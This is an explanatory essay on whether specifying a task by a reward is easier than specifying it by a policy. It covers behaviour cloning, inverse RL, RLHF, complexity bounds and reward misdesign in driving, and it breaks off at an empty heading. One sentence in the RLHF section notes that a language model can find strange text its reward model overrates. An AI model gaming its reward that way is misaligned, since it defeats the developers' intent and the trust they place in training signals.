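# Is specifying what to do easier than specifying how to do it? Reward learning versus behaviour cloning in deep learning

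## Rewards, policies and two ways to learn from an expert

An engineer who wants a machine to learn a task can describe the task in two ways. One is to supply a reward function, a rule that scores situations, actions or whole attempts, and let the machine find behaviour that scores well. The other is to supply recordings of somebody doing the task and train the machine to imitate what they show. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Roughly, the reward function specifies what to do and the policy specifies how to do it.

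Both descriptions can come from the same expert, because an algorithm can also work backwards from recorded behaviour to a reward that would explain it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that learn its hidden objective. In an early success for copying, ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network with one hidden layer of five units to turn a coarse image into a driving action. The system went on to drive across North America, and nobody had to define good driving. But in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued that the reward is the more succinct, robust and transferable description of a task, which suggests that a learner should recover the reward instead of copying the driver. Judging that suggestion requires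 knowing what each method does with the expert's data, which a toy problem can show.

### A robot in a maze

A robot moves on a three-by-three grid of square cells with a pillar in the centre cell. It starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a charging dock in the middle of the top row. Its first move can be up or right. After that, each cell allows only one move, which takes it further along its route to the dock. The route that starts upwards takes three moves (up, up, right), and the route that starts to the right takes five (right, right, up, up, left).

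Such problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The state is the robot's situation, here simply its cell. An action is a move the robot can make in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action. Every move succeeds on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the wheels might slip on one move in five, so that an attempt to go up leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.2. Both cases are "Markov" because the next cell depends only on the present cell and the chosen move, not on the path the robot took to get there. The horizon is the number of moves in one attempt, say ten.

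The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. Here it is −1 for every move and 0 once the robot has docked. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, so it is −3 by the short route and −5 by the long one. Many textbooks also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become −2.71 and −4.10, and the short route still has the higher return. The maze example doesn't need discounting because every attempt ends.

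A policy for this maze can be described by one number, the probability of going up at the start, because the other cells offer no choice. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the robot follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. On the dry floor, Q(start, up) = −3 and Q(start, right) = −5. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who knows the Q-function of the best policy can recover that policy by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

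The Q-function depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. If the floor is wet, the reward is still −1 per move, but the short route takes 3.75 moves on average, so the value of the start falls from −3 to about −3.75. A reward function therefore doesn't specify behaviour by itself. Getting from "what" to "how" also requires knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and a computation that combines this knowledge with the reward.

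A robot that always took the action with the higher Q would never go right. People are less consistent than that, and a model of a flawless expert would assign probability zero to any recording that contained a single detour. Much modern work therefore assumes a softer kind of optimality. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard version, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus, weighted by a number β, for the entropy (the randomness) of its choices. Exactly one policy does this best, the soft-optimal policy:

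π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here Q and V include the entropy bonus. When the number of actions is finite, V is the quantity that makes the probabilities sum to one:

V(s) = β · log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) credits both expressions to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how much more. In the maze with β = 1, V(start) is log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or −2.87, and the robot goes up with probability 0.88. That probability rises to 0.98 with β = 0.5 and falls to 0.62, close to an even chance, with β = 4. The one-way cells contain no randomness and earn no bonus, so −3 and −5 go into the formula unchanged.

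### Behaviour cloning

Suppose a warehouse worker steers the robot to its dock ten times by remote control, and a computer logs each cell and move. Each log is a demonstration, a record of what an expert saw and did. The worker goes up nine times and right once.

Behaviour cloning (BC) treats these logs as an ordinary prediction problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

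L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s),

with the sum running over every state and action in the logs. Training searches for the policy that makes L small. A policy that goes up half the time scores 6.93 on the ten runs. One that goes up 99 times in a hundred scores 4.70, nearly all of it from the single run to the right, which that policy treats as a freak event. The minimum, 3.25, lies at exactly 0.9, the worker's own frequency.

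A real robot's state may be a camera image that never occurs twice, so counting frequencies doesn't work. Gammelli and colleagues describe the general method: collect demonstrations, choose a family of functions such as neural networks of a certain shape, choose a loss, and adjust the parameters until the loss stops falling. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, engineers often use squared error instead of the log-likelihood. The network's actions in unvisited states then depend on the regularities it learned from the visited ones.

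The calculation did not use the position of the dock, the length of either route or the effect of a move. BC needs only the logs, so an engineer can run it on a laptop years after the recording, without using the robot.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same ten logs and looks for a reward function under which they make sense. Brown, in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides, puts the contrast in a pair of questions: BC answers "How?" and IRL answers "Why?". Most IRL algorithms share one loop:

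1. Propose a reward function.
2. Solve for the policy that is best, or soft-optimal, under it.
3. Compare that policy's behaviour with the expert's.
4. Adjust the reward to bring the two closer, and go back to step 2.

Suppose that the worker in the maze dislikes every move equally and that only the strength of the dislike is unknown. The reward is then −c per move, and the loop has to find c, with β fixed at 1. It can do this by comparing the average number of moves per run, which is 3.2 for the worker. With a first guess of c = 0.5, the soft-optimal robot goes up 73% of the time and averages 3.54 moves. This is more than the worker's average, so c has to rise. At c = 2 the robot goes up 98% of the time and averages 3.04 moves, so c has to fall. The loop settles near c = 1.1, where the robot goes up on 90% of runs and averages 3.2 moves. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues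 introduced in 2008, works the same way on a larger scale. It describes each route by a list of features, such as length, turns or time near people, and shifts the weight on each feature in proportion to the gap between the expert's average and the policy's.

Both methods produce a robot that goes up 90% of the time, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such agreement follows under certain conditions. But BC returns a probability that applies to the bottom-left cell, while IRL returns a penalty for each move, which someone could reuse on another floor plan. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular junction, and can fail at junctions where the expert never went. A learned reward might instead favour roads with high speed limits and few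 stop signs.

The figure of 1.1 depends on the assumption that β = 1. With β = 2, the loop would have settled on 2.2 and produced the same behaviour. The ambiguity is worse if the algorithm requires only that the expert's policy be optimal, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the worker's. Gammelli and colleagues therefore call the problem ill-posed, and IRL methods differ largely in the extra principle they use to choose among the rewards that fit.

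IRL also needs information about the dynamics, which BC does not. Step 2 is a complete planning or reinforcement learning (RL) problem, where RL means searching by trial and error for a policy with high return, and the loop solves this problem again after each adjustment. In the maze, the algorithm has to find out that setting off to the right leads to a five-move trip. It can do so from a model of the dynamics, from a simulator, or by letting the robot try. "Offline" variants use only the logs, but Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that without the dynamics, an algorithm cannot explore what would have followed from behaviour that the demonstrations do not contain. When IRL beats BC in an experiment, then, it has usually had an additional source of information, and learning a reward may or may not be the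 reason it did better.

### Rewards from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. Few people can control the joints of a many-legged robot well enough to show it how to walk, but almost anyone can watch two clips and pick the better walk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method based on such judgements. The current policy's behaviour is recorded in clips one to two seconds long. A person sees two clips side by side and picks one or declares a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learns to output rewards that predict the person's choices, while an RL algorithm trains the policy to score well on the reward model. Policy training, human comparison and reward-model training run at the same time, and each uses the output of another.

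The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write R(1) and R(2) for the total reward of each clip. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 beats 2) = exp R(1) / ( exp R(1) + exp R(2) ).

Two clips with equal total reward each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and every extra point of reward multiplies a clip's odds by e, or about 2.7. As in BC, the loss is a negative log-likelihood, here of the person's choices, so fitting the reward model is also supervised learning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward function.

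For the two routes of the maze, with returns of −3 and −5, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that the short one is preferred, the same as the soft-optimal robot's chance of going up when β = 1. Brown, following 2020 work by Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues, explains the match with a single model of choice that covers both comparisons and demonstrations. In this model, a person picks an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have done. Since the maze has only two routes, demonstrating one is the same choice as picking it in a comparison.

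In a building with a million possible routes, a single demonstration is evidence that one route is better than the other 999,999, provided that the demonstrator could have taken any of them and knew how good each was. A comparison shows only which of two routes is better, but the pair can include a route that no human driver would have found, or a terrible one, which skilled demonstrators rarely provide.

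### The same parts in a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which makes it an agent in an MDP. Sun and van der Schaar describe how the parts correspond. The prompt is the starting state. Each action is the choice of the next token, from a vocabulary that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries. The dynamics append the chosen token to the text, so choosing "is" after "The color of the sky" always leads to "The color of the sky is". The policy is the model itself, which computes a probability for every possible next token. The horizon is the limit on the length of an answer (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*).

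The translation removes one of the big differences between BC and IRL. A robotics team may spend months building a simulator, whereas the dynamics of text are known exactly and need no simulator. This is no longer true when a conversation has several turns, because the next state then depends on the user's reply, so Clay and colleagues leave that case out of their analysis. The language MDP still lacks a reward, since a request for advice doesn't come with a score for each possible answer.

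Developers can fill the gap with written answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning on prompts paired with good answers, usually written by people. It trains the model to predict each token of the answer from the text before it. The loss is the same L(π) as in the maze, but s is now the text so far and a is the next token.

The "what" route goes through a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a network learns to score answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, and RL then trains the language model to write answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score normally arrives once, at the end, for the answer as a whole. Developers also hold the model near its starting point, typically the SFT model. In the objective that Clay and colleagues give, training maximises the average of

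r(x, y) / β − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The constant β does much the same work as in the maze. A large β keeps the model close to its old habits, and a small one lets it chase the reward. Without the second term the model is liable to find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, and to lose its fluency along the way.

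For mathematics and code, a program can often replace human judgement by checking the final answer and returning a reward of 1 or 0. RL on such verifiable rewards uses the same methods as RLHF but skips reward learning, the step that fits a reward function to human data. Its successes are therefore evidence about optimising a reward that somebody could write down, not about inferring one.

Comparisons do not oblige anybody to learn a reward model, either. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, that adjust the language model on the preference data itself and skip the intermediate reward model. The kind of data and the thing that an algorithm fits to it are thus separate choices:

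| Data | Train a policy directly | Learn a reward, then optimise it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning; SFT for language models | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons | DPO and other direct alignment algorithms | Reward model plus RL, as in RLHF |

People who ask whether reward learning beats copying often have SFT and RLHF in mind, but these are in different rows and different columns of the table. Suppose a company trains one model with SFT on 10,000 written answers and another with RLHF on 10,000 comparisons, and users prefer the second. The reward may have been easier to learn than the policy. Or the comparisons may have carried information that the written answers lacked, such as which mistakes matter, in which case DPO on the same comparisons might have done as well. The RLHF model was also trained on answers it wrote itself (on-policy data), while the SFT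 model was trained only on other people's. To test whether specifying "what" is easier than specifying "how", an experiment has to compare methods within one row of the table and give them the same access to the environment.

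## The claim that a reward is the shortest description of a task

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to learn the reward because they thought that it, rather than the policy, gives the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. This became the field's standard motivation.

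Two examples make this claim intuitive. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) borrow one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A local friend drives a visitor to the airport through streets the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns, but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. *BXRL* (2026) gives a mechanical example, in which engineers reward a two-legged robot for forward velocity and it learns to stay upright and walk, although nobody has defined balance or a gait.

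*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned the idea into a method for tasks such as driving. It assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and shows that the learner comes close to the expert's performance after a small number of iterations, even if it never recovers the expert's reward. The method's success is therefore not evidence that it found the succinct definition of the task. Slides on this work from the University of Toronto nevertheless describe the reward as "often fairly succinct" and the policy as "typically very complex", and give policy simplicity as the assumption behind behaviour cloning. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* more carefully describes the reward as "often considered the most succinct description of a task". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) introduce the claim as a "presupposition",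 which seems accurate.

### Three adjectives and four kinds of ease

"Succinct", "robust" and "transferable" are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A succinct description is short, a robust one still produces good behaviour after a small error or a small change in conditions, and a transferable one works for another agent or in another place. "Drive to 14 Mill Lane" is succinct, but it does not transfer to a town without a Mill Lane. A fifty-page statement of what a passenger wants from any taxi ride would transfer well but would not be succinct.

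"Easier" is also ambiguous. It can mean easier to write down, and the founders of the field were pessimistic about writing down rewards. Abbeel and Ng motivate their method with the difficulty of writing an explicit formula for how a driver trades off competing goals. Such a reward can still be succinct, since a formula with five weights is short even if nobody can say what the weights are. Michaud and colleagues similarly expect human objectives to be too complicated to describe by hand. But they also expect that complexity to stay constant or grow slowly as agents become more capable, while the complexity of the agents' policies grows quickly.

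"Easier" can also mean describable in fewer bits, which is the literal meaning of "succinct", or learnable from few examples. How many examples the learner needs depends on how many candidates it has to choose among, and there can be very many even when the right one has a short description.

Finally, a reward may be easier to check, because a person can read it and see which behaviour it rewards. This is true of a hand-written reward, but a learned reward is usually a neural network, and Michaud and colleagues show how opaque even a simple one can be. They trained a network on the true rewards of a small grid game in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The network's outputs closely matched the true reward in that game, but hand-made test images revealed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. Both rules are short,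 and they agree in the training game because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

### Counting bits in a larger maze

Suppose a warehouse floor has 32 by 32 cells, or 1,024, with walls between some neighbouring cells and a charging dock in one of them. The reward is again −1 per move until the robot docks, so tasks differ only in the dock's position. Ten bits are enough to specify that position, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A policy stored as a table needs two bits per cell to specify one of four directions, or 2,048 bits in total. On this count, the reward is about 200 times shorter.

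But the robot needs a floor plan as well as the ten bits that specify the dock. Each of the 32 rows has 31 places where a wall could stand between neighbours, and so does each of the 32 columns. That makes 1,984 possible walls, at one bit each. The dock and the floor plan together take 1,994 bits, so the advantage over the table shrinks from 2,038 bits to 54. The robot also needs a program that turns the plan into moves, such as a search that counts outwards from the dock. Fifty-four bits is less than seven characters of text, so in any ordinary programming language the search program uses up the remaining advantage.

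If the maze has no loops, the two descriptions contain the same information. In that case, 1,023 open passages join the 1,024 cells, and the table has 1,023 useful arrows, because the dock needs none. Each arrow runs through a different passage, so the table is enough to draw the whole floor plan and mark the dock. The plan and the dock's location are also enough to fill in the table.

The reward is a much shorter description when the dock moves and the building stays the same. Separate tables for all 1,024 possible docks take about 2.1 million bits, while one floor plan and 1,024 dock positions take 12,224. The reward also seems to need less data, but this is mostly because the learner has few candidates to choose from. A learner that has the plan and knows that the task is to reach some cell can identify the dock from one demonstration, because the run ends there. A cloner choosing among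 the 1,024 policies that each lead to one cell could use the same run to pick the right one. Theorems on sample size make this point exact.

A shorter description can be less robust to errors. If one bit of the table is wrong, the robot makes a wrong move in one cell, which matters only if it passes through that cell. If the leading bit of the dock's row number is wrong, the robot drives to a place sixteen rows away. But if someone builds a new wall, the ten bits remain correct and a planner with an updated floor plan can still use them, whereas every arrow that relied on the old passage is now wrong.

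### How much shorter can a reward be?

A table is a wasteful way to write a policy. In an empty room, the rule "go along the row to the dock's column, then along the column to the dock" replaces all 2,048 bits of the table, and ten of the rule's bits give the dock's position. A fairer comparison uses each object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, and c below denotes any such constant.

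Start with any policy π that picks one action in each state. Define a reward that pays 1 for that action and nothing for any other:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

No behaviour can earn more than 1 per step, so π is optimal under this reward whatever the dynamics are. A program for R_π needs only the program for π and a line that compares two actions. Therefore

K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c.

So every policy has a reward that explains it and is hardly longer than the policy. But R_π is just the policy in another format, so it doesn't support the claim. It rewards turning left at a particular junction and doesn't refer to the dock. Nobody would call it the definition of the task, and it would be useless on another floor.

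An algorithm that searches for the shortest reward consistent with the data may well find one of this kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes a similar argument about people. Some degenerate combinations of a reward and a planner are close to the minimum complexity needed to explain human behaviour, and a reasonable account of what the person wants is probably more complex. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead uses sparsity, the number of transitions that need a reward, to exclude convoluted rewards. A reward for arriving at the dock needs at most four entries, one for each way in, while R_π needs one for every cell. Sparsity favours the reward that a human would recognise here, but only because somebody chose a measure that suits goals of the form "get to this place".

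The opposite bound limits how long the policy can be. Write a program that contains the reward, the dynamics and a planner. Given a state, it runs the planner and prints the best action. This program is itself an optimal policy, so the shortest optimal policy π* satisfies

K(π*) ≤ K(R) + K(dynamics) + K(planner) + c.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a version of this. In his version, the simplest of the best policies is at most as complex as the environment, reward included, plus the number of time steps, up to a constant. Moving K(R) to the left-hand side gives the most that anyone can save by stating the reward instead of the policy:

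K(π*) − K(R) ≤ K(dynamics) + K(planner) + c.

The planner can be the same software for every task, which leaves only the complexity of the environment. In the maze, that is the floor plan. Measured in bits, a reward is therefore much shorter than the policy only if the environment is complicated, and a learner that uses the reward has to get information about the environment from somewhere else. The shorter description saves work for a company that already has an accurate simulator, but not for a company that would have to build one.

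Chess shows that description length leaves out computation time. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses it as an example of a known reward. The rules take up a few pages, and a program that follows every line of play to its end and picks the best is shorter still. Perfect chess therefore has a short policy, but that policy would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. Hernández-Orallo also uses chess as an example, and warns that his argument fails for measures of complexity that take time into account, such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. If the gap between "what" and "how" is larger than the environment can explain, the reason is a limit on computation.

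### Cases where the policy is shorter

Under either bound, the true reward can still be far longer than the policy. Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with 1,000 doors. Each door pays its own fee, between 1 and 128 cents, and turning back pays nothing. A list of the fees takes 7,000 bits, but the best policy is "always go right", whatever the fees are. A robot could copy demonstrations of this policy without knowing the fees, which the demonstrations would not reveal. IRL could infer a shorter reward, such as one cent for each step to the right, but this only restates the policy as a reward. The fees would matter if the building added a lift that skipped half of the doors.

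In Hernández-Orallo's example, the environment's complexity comes instead from a stream of random symbols, which no program can compress. The environment shows the agent these symbols and rewards a simple response, such as repeating each one. A full description of the environment would have to include the whole stream, so it would be much longer than the policy, "repeat what you see".

He also points out that a slightly worse policy may be much simpler than the best one. In a maze without loops, the rule "keep your left hand on the wall" leads through every cell and uses each passage at most twice in a full tour. A robot that follows it on the 32-by-32 floor reaches the dock from any cell in at most 2,046 moves, without a floor plan or the dock's position. It only has to sense the walls around it, keep track of which way it is facing and detect when it has arrived. This policy is succinct,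 and it transfers to every other maze without loops. It is unacceptable if the robot must take the shortest route, but it may be good enough if the robot only has to be charged by morning.

A description of real preferences can also be very long. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps data to fit a reward with 360 million parameters for travellers' choice of route. A parameter count overstates the information in a network, and a worldwide table of routes would be even larger. Still, this reward needed far more than ten bits, because people weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery differently from place to place.

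Osa and colleagues recommend that an engineer choose between BC and IRL by asking which gives the most parsimonious description of the desired behaviour, since compact descriptions need less data. They write that this is often a direct mapping from features to actions or trajectories. For deliberative behaviour that looks far ahead, it may be more compact to state an optimisation problem and let a planner solve it. Steering a car within its lane is close to a direct mapping, which fits with ALVINN's success with five hidden units, while choosing a route across a city is closer to a planning problem. The bounds support their view that the shorter description depends on the task, which is a more modest position than Ng and Russell's.

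### What P versus NP adds to the argument

The best-known example of a gap caused by computation comes from complexity theory. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's size. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. The checker loosely resembles a reward, and the finder loosely resembles a policy.

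Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward can be easy to compute when the best policy is hard to compute. They build an MDP from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. The state contains the formula and the current values of the variables. With its first action, the agent either gives up, which earns 0.5, or goes on to set the variables one by one. It then earns 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Small, shallow logic circuits can compute both the reward and the dynamics. But choosing the best first action is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP), because the agent should go on if the formula has a solution and give up if it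 has none. If P and NP differ, no fast policy makes this choice correctly for every formula.

This shows that a task can have a reward that is easy to compute and a policy that is hard to compute, but not that the policy is long. Allender, Arora and colleagues explain the distinction in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, using the problem of colouring a graph in three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Such a colouring may be hard to find, but if one exists, a list with one colour per point describes it compactly. Similarly, the best behaviour for one particular formula with 100 variables fits into 101 bits, one for the choice to go on and 100 for the values.

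Allender and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which relies on a widely believed assumption from complexity theory. They construct a family of MDPs with compact dynamics and a very simple reward for which no circuit of polynomial size in the MDP's description can represent a good policy. This holds even if a "good" policy may fall well short of the best return. Good policies for these MDPs therefore require large circuits, in addition to being hard to find. But the theorem applies to circuits, which must produce their answer in a limited number of operations. The slow program that contains the reward, the dynamics and a planner is still short.

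These theorems also concern the worst case in families of problems whose size has no limit. Trying every assignment of 100 true-or-false variables at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, yet practical solvers can solve many much larger formulas because those formulas have structure. A robot in one warehouse faces one distribution of problems, and whether those problems are hard does not depend on P versus NP.

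The strongest reason for caution is that the analogy can favour copying. Someone who holds a reward still has to find behaviour that scores well, which is the hard step according to the theory. An IRL algorithm has to repeat this step each time it adjusts the reward. An expert's demonstration, by contrast, can contain the result that is hard to compute. For example, the 100 bits of a satisfying assignment could replace an astronomically long search. An easy check is of little help to a learner that can't generate good candidates and doesn't already have a capable planner.

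The reward also doesn't always provide a quick way to check what people care about. In the 3-SAT example, anyone can confirm that an assignment satisfies the formula. But if the agent gives up, there is no known fast method for confirming in general that no satisfying assignment exists. In the maze, an observer can see that the robot has docked after 80 moves, but has to solve the maze to know whether 60 would have been enough.

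### What a neural network can represent

A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of consecutive steps before it outputs an action, so it cannot run a long search in one pass. In deep learning, it therefore matters how large a network must be to compute the reward, the dynamics, the policy or the value function. Researchers call this required size representation complexity.

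Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example whose state s is a single number between 0 and 1. One action doubles s and keeps only the fractional part, and the other does the same after a tiny nudge. In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left. The agent earns about 1 whenever s is at least one half, meaning its first binary digit is 1. The nudge can flip a digit that will reach the front H steps later, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The best policy therefore nudges s whenever digit H + 1 is 0.

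For each action, the graph of the dynamics has at most three straight pieces, but the policy switches back and forth so often that its graph has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 for H = 10. Networks with the usual activation function also have graphs made of straight pieces, and Dong and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth would need exponentially many units to earn even 92% of the best return. In their experiments, standard algorithms with network policies or value functions failed to reach the best return even with sufficient data, while planning with the dynamics solved the problem efficiently. The policy is complex for a shallow network, though extra layers can multiply the number of pieces. It is still simple by Kolmogorov's measure, because "read digit H + 1" is a very short program.

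Russell returned to the subject in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023). In the paper's introductory example, the state is a row of switches, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns 1 for every step on which all are off. The value of a state depends on whether the number of switches that are on is even, because an odd number can never reach zero. Logic circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to compute this. The policy only has to flip two switches that are on, which is easy to compute. A task can therefore have a hard value function and an easy policy, and BC has to learn only the policy. Feng and Zhong show the same separation with a task about evaluating a logic circuit gate by gate, in which the best next step is easy to choose but its value is hard to compute.

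| Construction | Reward and dynamics | Best policy | Best value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting digits (Dong and colleagues) | Easy | Hard for shallow networks | Hard for shallow networks |
| Switches (Zhu and colleagues) | Easy | Easy | Hard for shallow logic circuits |
| 3-SAT (Feng and Zhong) | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Circuit evaluation (Feng and Zhong) | Easy | Easy | Hard |

Feng and Zhong infer a "potential" hierarchy in which the reward and dynamics are easiest to represent, followed by the policy and then the value function. They also tested it on four standard control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including a running cheetah and a humanoid. They trained an agent with the RL algorithm TD3, used it to generate between 30,000 and 300,000 samples, and fitted networks of several sizes to each function. In every setting, the error was largest for the value function, smaller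 for the policy, and smallest for the dynamics and the reward.

The ordering is consistent, but it only weakly supports the claim about rewards in general. The simulator's designers wrote those rewards as compact formulas, so we would expect networks to fit them easily. The policy in the test also came from a trained network. A network of the same shape could in principle reproduce it exactly, so the measured error partly reflects what training finds, not only what a network can represent. The ordering also need not hold in every task. Dong and colleagues note that the dynamics can be much more complex than the value function, for instance if the state includes intricate details that don't affect the reward.

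These results distinguish systems that plan while they act from systems that rely on a policy network, which is a different distinction from the one in the debate about copying. Most modern reward learning ends with a policy network. In RLHF, for example, the reward model guides training, but the language model then answers users by itself. If no network of that size and depth can represent a good policy, neither RL nor BC can train one to do so. To benefit from a reward that is easier to represent than the policy, a system has to keep the reward after training and use it to search while it runs, for example by writing many answers and returning the one that the reward model scores highest.

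## Writing a reward by hand compared with writing a policy by hand

Description length and network size don't measure how much work it takes a person to write a specification. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, share the common view that a reward is often easier to write than a policy, but add that it can be hard to write too. Even putting a peg in a hole requires a non-trivial reward if the robot's only input is camera pixels.

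### Where a few lines are enough

The rules for scoring a finished game of Go fit on a page. Programmers spent decades writing Go strategy by hand, and their programs stayed far below professional level. With only the result of each game as its reward, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned to play better than any human.

A programmer who wants a faster routine for multiplying matrices can time each candidate and compare its output with that of a slow, trusted routine. This test takes a few lines and works however the candidate does the multiplication. In mathematics, Fermat's last theorem can be stated in one line, but Andrew Wiles's proof is more than a hundred pages long. A proof checker such as Lean mechanically verifies every step of a formal proof. Once somebody has stated the theorem correctly in the checker's language, the result of that check can serve as the reward for a program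 that searches for proofs.

The claim is clearly true for tasks like these. But in each of them the computer already has all the information needed to judge success, whether that is a board position, a program's output or the text of a proof.

### Rewards for the physical world

A goal can be easy to state in words but hard to program. To check from a camera image whether a cup is on a table, a program has to find both objects among a million pixel values, in any light. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, note that hand-written rewards suit problems whose states consist of features people understand, or whose goals are easy to express in a programming language. For other problems, they learn the reward instead of having the user write it. The user labels video frames as examples or non-examples of a goal, and the output of a classifier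 trained on these labels serves as the reward. In a simple spacecraft-landing game, each goal, such as being level and nearly stationary, took about 400 labelled examples, even though the game supplied angle and speed as numbers.

Someone writing a reward for household work must also weigh one outcome against another. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier remark that it is hard to say what a scuffed wall or a dropped fork should cost in dollars.

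Driving combines both difficulties. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used RL for driving and studied ten of them in detail. For the nine where they could calculate the score of a whole trip, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed the higher score.

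A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward pays 1 point per kilometre and deducts 5 for a collision. On a 20-kilometre trip, a crash halfway earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while staying parked earns 0. With a penalty of 50, the crash scores −40 and the order is right. But the penalty also sets an acceptable level of risk. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving beats staying parked whenever

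20p − 40(1 − p) > 0,

which means whenever p is above two thirds. A car that crashed on three trips in ten would still score better by driving.

Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even under the strictest, a car would score higher by driving than by staying parked if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash matters less. A designer could also argue that a realistic crash penalty would teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training from a competent policy or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Even if a smaller penalty helps an untrained policy learn, it doesn't specify what good driving is.

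In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included terms for how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The standard textbooks warn against such terms, and Knox and colleagues summarise the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

### Experts at a simple task

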